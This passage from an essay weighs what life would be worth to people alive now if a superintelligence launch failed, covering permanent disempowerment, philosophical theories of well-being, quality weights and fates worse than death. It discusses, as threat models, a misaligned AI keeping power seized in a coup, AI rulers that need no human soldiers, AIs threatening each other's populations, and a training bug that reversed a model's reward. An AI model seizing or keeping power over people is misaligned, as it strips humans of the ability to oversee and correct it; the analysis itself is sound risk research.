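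Under a cruel world dictator, almost everyone alive could lose control over where they lived and what happened to them. Bales still wouldn't count humanity as disenfranchised, because his definition requires that humans in general lack influence, and the dictator would be a human shaping civilisation. Someone who thinks humanity can't decide its future unless many people take part would say that humanity had lost control too. The effect on each person's life would be the same under either definition.

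An attempted coup could also end in rule by misaligned AI. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one commenter argued that the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check. A misaligned AI could then keep the power for itself. If the commenter is right, the chances of a human takeover and an AI takeover depend on each other, and estimating them separately and adding them up would be a mistake.

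The available estimates don't separate the possibilities well. One forum commenter guessed about 40% for an outcome like gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power or the loss of democracy, several times his figure for a direct AI takeover. He didn't show how he reached the 40%. At most, his guess suggests that a calculation that includes only misaligned AI may leave out much of the danger.

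### Why the loss could last a lifetime

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines humanity's disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. For one person, the loss is permanent if it lasts for the rest of her life, which might be 40 years with today's lifespans. If she could live for 1,400 years, a regime that collapsed after two centuries would take only a seventh of her life, but that is still far more years than any past dictatorship could have taken from one person.

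Past regimes relied on the labour and obedience of the people they ruled, who could strike, desert or refuse to shoot. A coup in Moscow collapsed in August 1991 after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. AI might end that reliance, because a ruler could use robots and AI systems that follow orders in place of troops, and wouldn't have to worry about strikes if the factories ran themselves.

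Some dictatorships also ended because the ruler died. Francisco Franco governed Spain for nearly four decades, and the country held free elections less than two years after his death in 1975. The medicine that makes an early launch attractive would work for dictators too, so they could expect to live as long as everyone else in Bostrom's models, and an AI ruler wouldn't age at all.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that new inventions have often upset the balance of power, but would stop doing so once civilisation had invented everything important. Rulers with much better forecasts would also be less likely to lose power by mistake. And if defending territory became far easier than attacking it, especially across the distances between stars, no outsider could remove them. Better forecasts could help a ruler within a few years, while defence across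 interstellar distances matters more for the distant future than for anyone now alive.

Gradual disempowerment might be hard to reverse for a different reason, since there would be no ruler to remove. If AI ran the farms, hospitals and power stations, and people had forgotten how to run them, switching off the AI to regain control could kill many people.

### What could end it

Holden Karnofsky relied on the idea of permanent regimes in his "most important century" series, which argues that AI could shape the very long-term future during this century. But in *Weak point in “most important century”*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he listed the idea among the weakest parts of the series. He called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. That criticism applies most strongly to societies that last for billions of years. A regime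 that lasts for one lifetime is much easier to imagine, because some have already lasted that long. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, through two changes of leader and without advanced AI.

Rivalry is probably the best reason to expect change sooner. People or AIs who share power may fall out, and the weaker ones may offer the public rights or money in return for support. But the public would need something to offer back, and automation takes away much of what it had. Rivals might also settle their differences without consulting anyone else, or fight a war that killed the people caught between them.

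AI enforcement could fail as well. A ruler who no longer needed soldiers would still depend on the people who built and maintained his AI, and they might have secretly made it loyal to them. But if they used it to overthrow him, they might take his place.

Jedlička thinks predictions of steady decline underestimate how often history changes direction. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. His argument is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but a weaker reason to expect people to escape it once it has happened, because by then they may have lost the power to decide.

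A person could also regain control of her own life without humanity regaining control of its future. A secure ruler, human or AI, might let people live where they liked and do what they wanted, because this would take almost no resources and threaten no one. A ruler who refused at first would have centuries to grant these freedoms, but could also take them away again.

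## What a life without control is worth to the person living it

Suppose Ines, who is 45, lives under a secure ruler that treats people well. She is healthy and will stay healthy, and she has a comfortable home, plenty to eat and friends nearby. But neither she nor anyone else can vote the ruler out, win a court case against it or move beyond its reach. It makes no difference to her whether an AI seized power, a few people did, or institutions slowly stopped needing humans.

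A pace calculation needs a quality weight for a year of Ines's life. A weight of 1 is the average for people alive now, many of them poor or sick, so comfort and good medicine alone might put her above 1. To isolate the effect of powerlessness, it is better to compare her with someone who has the same health, home and friends but also has a say in how they are governed, and to ask what share of the year's value Ines loses without that say.

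How much a life without influence over the government is worth to the person living it depends on what the ruler does. A lenient ruler lets her choose her job, her town and her partner, while a strict ruler keeps her healthy and well fed but makes those choices for her. She has no influence over the government in either case, but only the strict ruler takes away her control over her own life.

### Pleasure, desires and lists

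Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three groups. Hedonists think how well a person's life goes for her depends entirely on how pleasant or painful it feels. Desire theorists think it depends on whether she gets what she wants, even if she never finds out. List theorists think some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Most of their lists include autonomy, or running one's own life, along with things like friendship, knowledge and achievement.

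A hedonist would say that Ines has lost nothing under the lenient ruler if she feels as cheerful as she would in a democracy. He would say the same about the strict ruler, though people rarely stay cheerful when someone else chooses their job and spouse.

A desire theorist would need to know what Ines wants. If she mostly wants good dinners and time with her friends, she loses very little under a lenient ruler. If she wants to live under a government she helped choose, that desire will go unmet for the rest of her life. The strict ruler would frustrate almost anyone's desires every day.

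A list theorist would judge her life to be worse in both cases, and much worse under the strict ruler. Nobody has a formula for how much worse. If autonomy were one of five equally important goods and the strict ruler destroyed it without touching the others, she would lose a fifth of the value of her life. But the other goods may depend on autonomy. A marriage the ruler arranged or a career it assigned might be worth less to her than one she had chosen.

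The three theories therefore disagree most about a contented person under a lenient ruler, because they differ on whether anything matters to her besides how her life feels. To test whether anything else matters, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great poem or falling in love, while they forgot that they were plugged in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84% of participants refused to plug in when Dan Weijers put Nozick's 1974 version to them, and that 71% refused a shorter version in another study. If only pleasant experience mattered to people, they should have accepted. Many textbooks have treated the thought experiment as a decisive argument against hedonism.

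The best reply is that people are simply reluctant to leave the life they know. Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking people to imagine they were already in the machine. Only 13% chose to leave when told that their real life would be spent in a maximum-security prison, but that prospect would put most people off. When told only that their real life would be very different, participants split roughly evenly, so far fewer chose reality than in Weijers's study. Weijers also asked what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half his life in the machine, and 55% chose the machine. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard again argues that reluctance to change and aversion to risk may explain why people originally refused to enter the machine.

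Other philosophers have tried to save Nozick's argument by removing the choice. They compare two lives that feel exactly the same, one of which rests on a deception. In Shelly Kagan's example, a businessman dies happy, believing that his family loved him and his colleagues respected him, when they were only using him. Similarly, if a ruler staged elections and made up the results, Ines would feel just like a voter in a real democracy, yet most people would probably think she was worse off. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend hedonism, reply that people prefer the genuine life because it does more good for others, which doesn't make it better for the person living it.

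This argument is unresolved, and resolving it wouldn't settle the value of control. Nozick's machine tests whether people care about reality. Someone who freely decides to plug in has exercised control over her life, whereas Ines never agreed to her ruler. The experiments do show that a thoughtful person could be a hedonist, and so could reasonably believe that a contented Ines has lost nothing.

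### A kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit has long argued that a person can be unfree even if nobody interferes with her. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) explains that someone dominates her in a choice if he has the power to interfere in it more or less at will. His example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but lets her say what she likes at election time. She speaks freely only because he permits it. Ines is in the same position under the lenient ruler whenever she changes jobs or moves house.

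The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a slave whose master is generally well-meaning. Over the years the slave learns to read his master's moods and stay on his good side, so the master interferes with him less and less. It would be strange to say that he is becoming freer. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

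Pettit thinks people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Ines couldn't do that with her ruler. However kind it was, she would have reason to flatter it and watch what she said. If she did so for the rest of her life, even a hedonist would have to count the anxiety as a harm to her.

Critics of this theory answer that people should care only about how secure they are from interference. If the ruler were certain never to bother Ines, they argue, its unused power would take nothing from her. Pettit replies that a master with a reliably sweet temper is still a master. That may be true, but it is a claim about freedom, and a quality weight measures how well her life goes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also separates the two. It treats freedom from domination as one good among several, and says that a slave whose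 master loses some power over him has more freedom but not necessarily more well-being. Pettit gives a good reason to think Ines is unfree, but he doesn't show how much worse her life is.

A more radical objection is that everybody is dominated already. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, imagines a young Dalit man in an Indian village where upper-caste people once lynched Dalits for using the communal well. He is strong and carries a knife, so no single attacker could hurt him. His neighbours no longer believe in caste and have no wish to attack him. But several of them could still attack him together if they changed their minds, and only their consciences prevent it. If depending on other people's goodwill makes a person unfree, then he is unfree, and so is anyone who lives among other people.

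Pettit could reply that no single villager has power over the young man, so none dominates him. But even if Simpson is right, the young man is much safer than Ines, because several neighbours would have to turn against him at once. A single ruler could turn against Ines, and she would have nobody to run to.

This difference matters more the longer she lives. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the lenient ruler turns strict or that a strict one replaces it. The chance of this happening within 40 years is about one in three. Within the 1,400 years that Bostrom expects people to live after a successful launch, it is practically certain, and on average it happens after about a century. So the long life that makes superintelligence attractive also makes her more likely to end up under a strict ruler. A pace calculation should count this danger only once, either by giving the good years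 less weight or by allowing for a chance that they end.

Powerlessness could also hurt by making people feel inferior. Pettit discusses Niko Kolodny's view that the more serious wrong is for one person to rank below another. Kolodny holds that only individual human beings can rank above or below one another. If so, a dozen oligarchs who ruled the world would make Ines their inferior, but an AI that ruled it in the same way might not. Some people might find it less humiliating to obey a machine, and others might find it worse.

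### Contentment that the ruler produces

A hedonist would take Ines's word if she said she was happy, but people often learn to want only what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster called such desires adaptive preferences and compared them to those of Aesop's fox, who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguished these preferences from a deliberate decision to want less, because the fox doesn't notice that he has changed his mind.

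The economist Amartya Sen thought this made reported satisfaction a poor guide to how well the world's poorest people were doing. He cited a survey from 1944, the year after a famine in Bengal. Of the widowers who answered, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health. Only 2.5% of the widows did, though they were among the most deprived people in Bengal. The widows had probably stopped expecting to feel well. If Ines's grandchildren grow up never having heard of a government that people could vote out, they may be equally unlikely to complain.

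This doesn't prove that they would be badly off. Someone who never wanted a vote doesn't suffer from lacking one, and people in free countries also adapt their ambitions to what they can achieve. The widows' answers are suspicious because good health is valuable whether or not a person has learned to live without it. Hedonists and list theorists disagree about whether political power is valuable in the same way.

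The case is different if the ruler sets out to make people content. It could censor the news, invent foreign enemies or give every child an AI companion that praised the regime. Pettit counts deceiving someone or manipulating her understanding as interference in her choices, just as he counts threats. By that standard, a ruler who lets Ines choose her own job but secretly shapes what she wants isn't lenient.

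A hedonist would still count Ines's pleasure in full, and so would a desire theorist who accepted all desires at face value. But many desire theorists count only the desires a person would keep if she knew the facts, including how she came to have them. Ines might be glad to learn that a therapist had taught her to worry less about politics, but she would probably be furious to learn that her ruler had done it to prevent a revolt. On this version of the theory, contentment produced by that kind of manipulation is worth much less to a person than it seems to her.

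In the most extreme case, the ruler rewires her brain. Greenblatt already counts this as death in his estimates if she would have considered it as bad as death, so anyone who uses his numbers shouldn't also count her as a contented survivor.

### What studies of control have found

Psychologists have tested whether more control makes people happier or healthier, most famously in nursing homes. In 1976 Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin published an experiment on two floors of a home in Connecticut. On one floor, the 47 residents in the study heard a talk about how much they could decide for themselves. *Flipping Patients and Frames* mentions the arrangement of their furniture as an example. These residents also chose a plant to look after. The 44 residents on the other floor heard that the staff would take care of them, and the nurses watered their plants.

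Three weeks later, the researchers judged that 93% of the first group had improved overall, compared with 21% of the second. After 18 months, 15% of the first group had died, compared with 30% of the second. These results made the experiment famous. *The distinctiveness of human aging II* still cites it as a classic, and also cites later reforms that let residents decide when to get up and have breakfast. But only 7 people had died in the first group and 13 in the second, and after Rodin and Langer corrected a statistical error, the difference no longer met the usual standard of significance. The study also compared only two floors, so something else about those floors could have affected the result.

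Another experiment from 1976 suggests that predictability, rather than control itself, may have been what helped. Richard Schulz arranged for students to visit residents of a retirement home. Residents who chose when the visits took place did better than those whose visitors came at random, but residents who were only told the time in advance did just as well. A lenient ruler could easily offer that predictability. When the visits stopped, both groups that had benefited got sharply worse, while the others stayed about the same. People who lose control may therefore suffer more than people who never had it.

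There is more modern evidence, but it is mostly correlational. *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences* (Bradshaw, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of 18 studies and found a correlation of 0.33 between residents' sense of autonomy and their well-being. That is fairly strong for psychology, but it accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in residents' well-being. Feeling controlled had a weaker, negative correlation with well-being (−0.16). Depressed people may also feel less in control, so the causation could run in the other direction. Bradshaw and colleagues found only two randomised trials, in which support for residents' autonomy reduced anxiety and increased physical activity.

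The Whitehall II study of British civil servants is the usual evidence that low control damages physical health. In 1997 Hans Bosma and colleagues reported on about 10,000 of them, who were followed for an average of five years. Those who had little control over their work in two successive surveys had nearly twice the odds of developing heart disease as those who had a lot of control in both.

Later research has found a much smaller effect. Bonde, Skaaby and colleagues (2026) reviewed 26 studies in *The demands–control–support work stress model and risk of ischemic heart disease*. Workers with low job control had a 10% higher risk of heart disease, and those with job strain, which combines low control with high demands, had a 14% higher risk. When researchers mostly rated strain by occupation instead of asking each worker, the extra risk fell to 6% and could have been due to chance. Bonde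 and colleagues concluded that the evidence for a causal link was limited and that any real effect was probably small. *Persistent and changing job strain and risk of coronary heart disease*, a study of 1.66 million Danish employees, found a 20% higher risk both among people whose job strain had just begun and among those whose strain had just ended.

This matters little for Ines's heart, because medicine that kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old would prevent heart disease anyway. But it is a warning, because a striking early result about control shrank considerably once researchers had better data.

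Surveys that compare countries come closer to measuring political freedom. In 2008 Ronald Inglehart and colleagues reported that happiness had risen between 1981 and 2007 in 45 of the 52 countries with enough data, and that it tended to rise most where people felt increasingly free to choose how to live. But the survey question was about people's own lives, and people can feel free without being able to change their government. In the *World Happiness Report* for 2025, the United Arab Emirates, where citizens cannot vote their rulers out, ranked above both Britain and the United States. Most residents are foreigners who chose to come and can go home, which Ines can't, and some residents may be careful about what they tell an interviewer. Still, the ranking is hard to reconcile with the idea that people without political power must be unhappy.

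The strongest evidence that people can adapt comes from locked-in syndrome, in which brain damage leaves a person fully conscious but almost completely paralysed, often able to communicate only by moving their eyes. Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues surveyed members of a French patients' association in 2011. Of the 65 people whose answers they could use, 72% said they were happy and 82% were satisfied with their personal relationships, according to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*. A separate study followed 39 patients for six years, and almost three-quarters reported that their quality of life had stayed the same or improved. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, note that relatives and carers tend to assume patients are less happy than they are.

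In the same survey, only 21% of the patients spent most of the day on activities they considered important, and 40% were unhappy with their part in social life. While just 7% wished for euthanasia, 58% said they wouldn't want doctors to resuscitate them after a cardiac arrest. If all 65 people answered both questions, at least 30% of them were happy and yet didn't want to be revived. The survey may also overstate how happy such patients are, because only about half of the people Bruno's team contacted replied, and the most miserable patients may have died or ignored the survey.

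All this evidence comes from people living in societies that were not built to keep them powerless. A nursing-home resident may have a daughter who will complain to the manager, and an unhappy civil servant can resign. Locked-in patients have lost much more control over their bodies than Ines would lose even under the strict ruler, but the people around them try to give some of it back. Nobody has studied people who might live for centuries and who, like everyone they know, have permanently lost political power. The studies make it unlikely that a comfortable person would be miserable simply because she lacked control, but they are very little help in judging whether she would be better off with it.

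### Whether ordinary people have much power to lose

One could object that Ines never had any real power to lose. Before the takeover she was one of eight billion people and couldn't change the course of history. Her vote would almost certainly never have decided an election. If humanity loses its ability to shape the future, a few thousand politicians, executives and generals lose power they had, but she doesn't.

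The objection is right about her personal influence, but she also benefited from other people's. On Pettit's account, as Simpson sets it out, the state protects each citizen from other citizens, and the citizens protect each other from the state, because the government knows that they would vote, protest, disobey or finally revolt if it abused its power. Someone who has never voted or marched still gets this protection, because an official who wants to seize her house has to worry about a judge, a newspaper and the next election.

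Once a ruler no longer needs workers, soldiers or voters, everyone loses the protection that came from being needed, all at once. A person might not notice any difference for years, unless the ruler wanted something of hers, such as her house. Collective disempowerment therefore harms her mainly by making her life less secure, as living under a kind master would.

The protection has never been reliable, though. Simpson points out that people strong enough to restrain a government are also strong enough to crush any individual or minority they dislike. A Dalit family whose neighbours still uphold the caste system might be safer under a distant ruler who didn't care about caste. Most of the world's population already lives without free and fair elections, so they have much less protection to lose. For some of them, a lenient AI ruler might be an improvement. Averaged over everyone alive, the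 harm from losing political power should therefore be smaller than a citizen of a stable democracy might expect.

### A world that people understand

Kulveit's complaint that QALYs leave out things ordinary people care about is stronger when people lose control over their lives. He mentioned happy lives for their children, and said people may also want to live in a world they understand. Ines could lose both even if she had centuries of good health.

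Bostrom answered that AI could help people understand the world by explaining it better and perhaps by making them more intelligent. He added that most people don't understand their world now, including their phones and much of their government, and that even physicists lack a theory of quantum gravity. That is a good reply if the launch goes well. After a catastrophe, Ines would have to rely on explanations from a ruler that might have reasons to mislead her, and she would most need to understand what that ruler planned to do.

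His answer about children, that concern for elderly parents pulls the other way, concerns the best launch date and doesn't help to value a life after a failed launch. If Ines has a daughter, Ines knows that the girl will never have a say either, and there may be no elderly parent whose rescue makes up for that. A daughter who is already alive counts in the calculation herself. On the person-affecting view, a daughter born after the takeover doesn't, so her prospects count only through what Ines wants for her.

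How much people want such things is uncertain. In the same discussion, a commenter argued that people care only weakly about humanity's distant future, since they are having fewer children and spend little on later generations. He cited a study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which people asked in the simplest way didn't consider human extinction uniquely bad. Another commenter replied that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if all living people stayed happy until they died. Both can be right, because people can care about humanity's future without giving up much for it. For a desire theorist, this means collective disempowerment deprives most people of something they want, but probably not of a large part of what makes their lives good.

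### A range of quality weights

Health economists often estimate a quality weight by asking people how much time they would give up to be healthy. Someone who would accept nine years in perfect health instead of ten with an illness gives life with the illness a weight of 0.9. If Ines expects to live another 100 years under her ruler, she can likewise ask how many of them she would give up for a say in her government, or for control over her own life.

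People seem very reluctant to trade length of life for quality of life. Bostrom cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year for excellent health. That implies that they valued a year of their current life, which most healthy people would find hard, at no less than 0.92 of a year in excellent health. The patients' relatives and other representatives expected them to give up more. But some people have risked their lives for political freedom, and dissidents have gone to prison for it when they could have lived comfortably by keeping quiet.

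The table gives a range for each ruler. The middle column applies if Ines's life with control would be worth 1, and the last column applies if it would be worth 2, as in Bostrom's example of life after a successful launch.

| Ruler | Share of value lost | Weight if a free life is worth 1 | Weight if a free life is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0–25% | 0.75–1 | 1.5–2 |
| Strict, but keeps her comfortable | 25–70% | 0.3–0.75 | 0.6–1.5 |

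These numbers are judgements, and no study has measured them. Under the lenient ruler, a hedonist who expects Ines to be content would choose no loss. A list theorist might choose 25% if they think that having a political voice and not living by someone else's permission are among the most important things in life. Under the strict ruler, someone who chooses 25% is assuming that people adapt about as well as the happier locked-in patients. Someone who chooses 70% is assuming that love, work and friendship lose most of their value when someone else controls them.

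If a free life is worth 1, reasonable single guesses are 0.9 for life under the lenient ruler and 0.55 under the strict one. At those values, Ines would give up 10 of her 100 years for a say in her government, and 45 for control over her own life. People who value independence far more could defend lower numbers, but a weight near zero is hard to defend for someone who is healthy, safe and among friends. The ranges don't apply to people whose rulers neglect or torment them.

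## Suffering worse than death

Ines's life is worth living under both rulers, because even the strict one keeps her healthy and comfortable. A crueller or more careless ruler might not. A state worse than death is one that a person would rather die than live in, and it has a negative quality weight. If enough living people ended up in such states after a launch, the catastrophe value would fall below zero, and everyone dying at once would no longer be the worst way for a launch to fail.

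### A fourth outcome

The LessWrong commenter who warned of inescapable servitude, cousin_it, wrote that Bostrom compares three outcomes: people go on living and dying as they do now, AI gives everyone a long life, or AI kills everyone. Servitude would be a fourth, which he thought typical of AI launches that nearly succeed. He worried most about powerful people making AI obey them and using it to dominate everyone else forever. Someone had told him that a few of the powerful would be kind enough to set up "nature preserves" where the powerless could live happily. He replied that people have other urges besides kindness and asked why most of the powerless would end up in a preserve and not with somebody nastier, but got no answer.

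One person replied that servitude loses its economic purpose once machines do everything better than people. Plantation owners wanted cotton and sugar, and a ruler with robots can have both without owning anybody. This person granted that a sadist might still mistreat people, but thought a merely selfish ruler would help the poor if it cost him almost nothing.

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, discuss a similar argument that people who do cruel things are generally "not evil, just lazy". Factory farms exist because they produce cheap meat, and they might close if meat grown from cells became cheaper. Machines have already reduced the demand for forced labour. But efficiency reduces cruelty only when the kinder method is also cheaper.

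cousin_it replied that powerful people want to feel superior, so economics wasn't the point. He recalled that when he first went to a restaurant with waiters, as a child, being served seemed partly an ugly ritual of dominance.

Another commenter expected that if a technology executive became god-emperor, everyone would have luxury and eternal life but be brainwashed into expressing gratitude. He found this far from ideal but arguably much better than the present, in which everybody dies. Others feared that a person with total power could make people fight a war for show, breed them selectively or sell them. One asked "How's veganism doing?", pointing to the similar power humans already have over animals.

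The economic reply is convincing about mass forced labour. It doesn't rule out servants kept for the pleasure of being obeyed, but a ruler can enjoy only so many. If a thousand rulers each kept a thousand unwilling servants, that would be a million people, or one in 8,000 of those now alive. A vain ruler who wanted deference from everybody could get it while leaving most people about as well off as Ines. Mass servitude is therefore much easier to imagine than mass servitude that is worse than death.

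### Cruelty, threats, indifference and near misses

Cruelty might spread further as punishment than as entertainment. Sotala and Gloor think active sadism is fairly rare today, but point out that many people still want criminals to suffer severely. A ruler could want the same for dissidents, a hated minority or the losing side of a war. About 11 million people are in prison today, or roughly one in 700. A vindictive regime with AI police could imprison many more and keep them alive for as long as it wanted to punish them.

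Threats could cause suffering even if nobody wanted it. Suppose two AI-run powers are too strong to conquer each other, and one of them cares about the people living under it. The other could threaten to harm those people unless it is given territory. Sotala and Gloor mention this kind of blackmail as one reason an AI might mistreat minds. Making an AI care about people therefore also gives its enemies a way to put pressure on it. Most threats should never be carried out, because both sides do better if they settle. But the same is true of human governments, and they still fight wars when each misjudges what the other will accept.

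In his 2022 book *Avoiding the Worst*, Tobias Baumann sorts such risks by cause, calling suffering "agential" when somebody intends it and "incidental" when it is a side effect. An AI indifferent to people might cause incidental suffering by running detailed simulations of humans to study their psychology, or by building worker programs that feel pain because pain is an efficient way to control behaviour. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom noted that anxious or unhappy minds might be the most productive in a world of uploaded workers. The economist Robin Hanson expects uploaded workers to be mostly happy.

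These examples mostly involve digital minds, so they would affect someone alive today only if an AI uploaded their mind. An indifferent AI would soon have little use for people with bodies. It might study a few of them and let the rest go hungry or fall ill. That would be terrible, but people who are starving, or sick without medicine, would die long before they had suffered for centuries.

Some researchers worry more about an AI with nearly right goals than one with alien goals, because the first would have a reason to keep people alive. Its makers might have taught it to prevent death but not to care whether a life was worth living. Or it might have a mistaken idea of what people enjoy and ignore their complaints.

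A small error can make an AI pursue the opposite of its intended goal. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, describes how the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while training a language model on human ratings. The model still wrote fluent English, but it learned to write the kind of text that the raters had scored lowest. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the training had finished. In that case they could fix the bug and start again.

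A near miss seems more likely to produce a world that is boring, patronising or strange than one so bad that people would rather die than live in it. Almost everyone hates severe pain and makes that clear, so the wish to avoid it is one of the easiest human preferences for an AI to learn. An AI that had learned most of what people value would probably have learned that too.

### Whether such suffering is "arcane"

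One reader defended the omission, saying he thought Bostrom had deliberately left out fates worse than death as part of the "arcane" matters that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* sets aside. He also thought the danger could be put in familiar terms, by asking people to imagine that their political enemies win forever. Someone else replied, "Fates worse than death are hardly arcane. They occur every day." He added that any medicine able to repair the body cell by cell would also make it possible to hurt people far more than anyone can now.

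Bostrom doesn't name fates worse than death in his list of arcane matters. The list includes aliens, unusual decision theories, trade between superintelligences, anthropics (reasoning from the fact that one exists), the idea that the world is a simulation, religion, digital minds whose welfare matters and the ethics of infinite worlds. It ends with "and whatnot", which could cover almost anything, but Bostrom also gives a test. A consideration is mundane if most educated people would understand it and wouldn't find it outlandish, once they had accepted the technology he assumes. The possibility that a dictator would torment his prisoners easily meets that test.

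Fates worse than death are also common enough to matter. *How to define and quantify a bad death in palliative home care?* (2025) examined the records of 16,586 Canadians receiving palliative care at home and found that 8.8% had horrible or excruciating pain that medication didn't control. Some of them would probably rather have been dead, though the records don't show how many.

The reader was partly right, though. Leaving out arcane considerations does exclude some routes to suffering worse than death, since suffering in simulations involves digital minds, and blackmail between AIs is closely related to trade between superintelligences. But it doesn't exclude cruel rulers or an AI that refuses to let people die. Those are missing from the models because Bostrom makes the simplifying assumption that a failed launch kills everyone immediately, not because they are strange.

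### People alive now and everyone who might come later

Researchers usually discuss extreme suffering from AI as suffering risks, or s-risks. Sotala and Gloor define an s-risk as one that would cause severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. They cite estimates that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds and that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. If a tiny fraction of those minds had terrible lives, they would greatly outnumber everyone who has ever lived. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* also starts from the possibility that the number of future beings will be astronomical.

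A pace calculation counts only the about eight billion people now alive, so it can leave out an s-risk and include suffering too small to be one. A galaxy full of suffering programs would be one of the worst s-risks imaginable, but it would add nothing to the calculation if everyone now alive had died or was living comfortably. The calculation would have to include every victim of a regime that tormented a million living people for centuries, even though that is far too few people for an s-risk.

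This also limits how useful the probabilities in that literature are. Sotala and Gloor argue that s-risks are about as probable as extinction, and they support this by describing ways such suffering could come about. Many of these involve minds that don't exist yet. They also give reasons for optimism, such as Bostrom's point that a civilisation able to settle space could easily give everyone a decent life, and the observation that nobody wants things to go badly for its own sake. They answer that competition can push people into results none of them wanted, as arms races do.

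The best-known survey question, from AI Impacts, asked researchers about extinction and disempowerment but not suffering, so it can't tell us how likely suffering worse than death is. The chance can be estimated by combining smaller guesses, but the result varies enormously with those guesses. Suppose an AI catastrophe leaves at least some survivors 75% of the time, as Greenblatt guesses for takeovers. For a particular person to end up in lasting agony, someone in power must have a reason to make people suffer, nobody must stop it, and that person must be one of the victims. If each of these has a 20% chance given the ones before it, the person's overall chance is 0.6%. If each has a 1% chance, it is less than one in a million. The first estimate is 8,000 times the second, and a sensible person could hold either.

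For people now alive, lasting agony seems much less likely than comfortable powerlessness, since most rulers would gain nothing from inflicting it. Any more specific estimate of the odds would be a guess.

### What patients and the public consider worse than death

Many people say that some medical conditions are worse than death. In a 2016 study by Emily Rubin and colleagues, which Sotala and Gloor cite, a majority of hospital patients with severe illnesses said this of incontinence, of relying on a feeding tube and of being unable to get out of bed. *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients with Permanent Loss of Cognitive Capacities?* reports that even doctors have rated a vegetative state as worse than death, and that people considered a minimally conscious state worse still. But it notes that people who call a condition worse than death don't necessarily mean that patients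 with it would rather be dead.

Essel, Akweongo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 28 people in Ghana for *“It Is Better For Me To Die Than To Be Disgraced”*. The interviewees named conditions involving immobility, pain, and anxiety or depression as worse than death. One reason they gave was the financial burden on themselves and their relatives. That reason might disappear in a society made rich by AI.

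Healthy people are also poor at predicting how they would feel, as the contented locked-in patients show. Seriously ill people tend to value their lives quite highly. *Cost-effectiveness of recommended nurse staffing levels for short-stay skilled nursing facility patients* reports that a large American study asked such patients how much time they would trade for perfect health. On a scale where 1 is perfect health, their answers gave their lives an average weight of 0.73 on the third day in hospital and 0.79 two months later.

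Unrelieved pain is probably harder to get used to than paralysis. In *Perspectives and attitudes of South African medical professionals towards active euthanasia*, almost all the doctors and other professionals interviewed considered suffering that nobody could relieve to be worse than death, and all of them could think of patients who had seemed worse off than dead. But they were judging other people's lives. Families often disagree when a clinician thinks a patient has what Fiester, in *Surrogate Wars*, calls a "value-negative existence", a life with more suffering than any benefit could justify. Sotala and Gloor cite better evidence from patients who chose euthanasia where it was legal, because those patients were judging their own lives and acted on their judgement.

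### How economists put a number on it

Health economists often describe a person's condition with the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The current version has five levels for each, from no problems to extreme ones, which makes 3,125 possible health states. Researchers ask members of the public to compare some of these states, then use the answers to calculate a weight for every state.

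In *Does context matter?* (2025), the choices of participants in Australia implied that 15.5% of the health states were worse than being dead. The figure was 12.2% in the United Kingdom and 5.3% in Ireland. When the researchers added that the person had three months to live and limited support, the figures rose to 32.5%, 24.6% and 14.7%. The symptoms were the same, so participants were evidently also judging whether anyone would help and whether there was anything to look forward to. People under a cruel ruler might have no one to help them and nothing to look forward to.

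The weight of the worst state, with extreme problems in all five areas, also varies a lot. It is −0.285 in England's 2018 value set and −0.974 in Ireland's from the same year. The English and the Irish are unlikely to differ that much in what they can bear, so some of the gap probably comes from how researchers collected and analysed the answers.

The usual time trade-off question, how many years a person would give up to be healthy, doesn't work if she would refuse to spend any time in the state. Many studies therefore put ten healthy years in front. The participant compares ten healthy years followed by ten bad ones with a shorter life of *x* healthy years and nothing after. When the two seem equally good, the weight *w* of the bad state satisfies

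10 + 10*w* = *x*, so *w* = (*x* − 10)/10.

Someone who would accept six healthy years instead of ten to avoid the bad decade gives it a weight of −0.4. Someone who would give up all ten gives it −1. She may think the state is far worse than that, but she has no more years to give up, so −1 is the lowest weight the question can produce.

The lowest possible weight depends on how many healthy and bad years the question includes. It would be −2 for 20 healthy years followed by ten bad ones, and −10 for ten healthy years followed by a single bad one.

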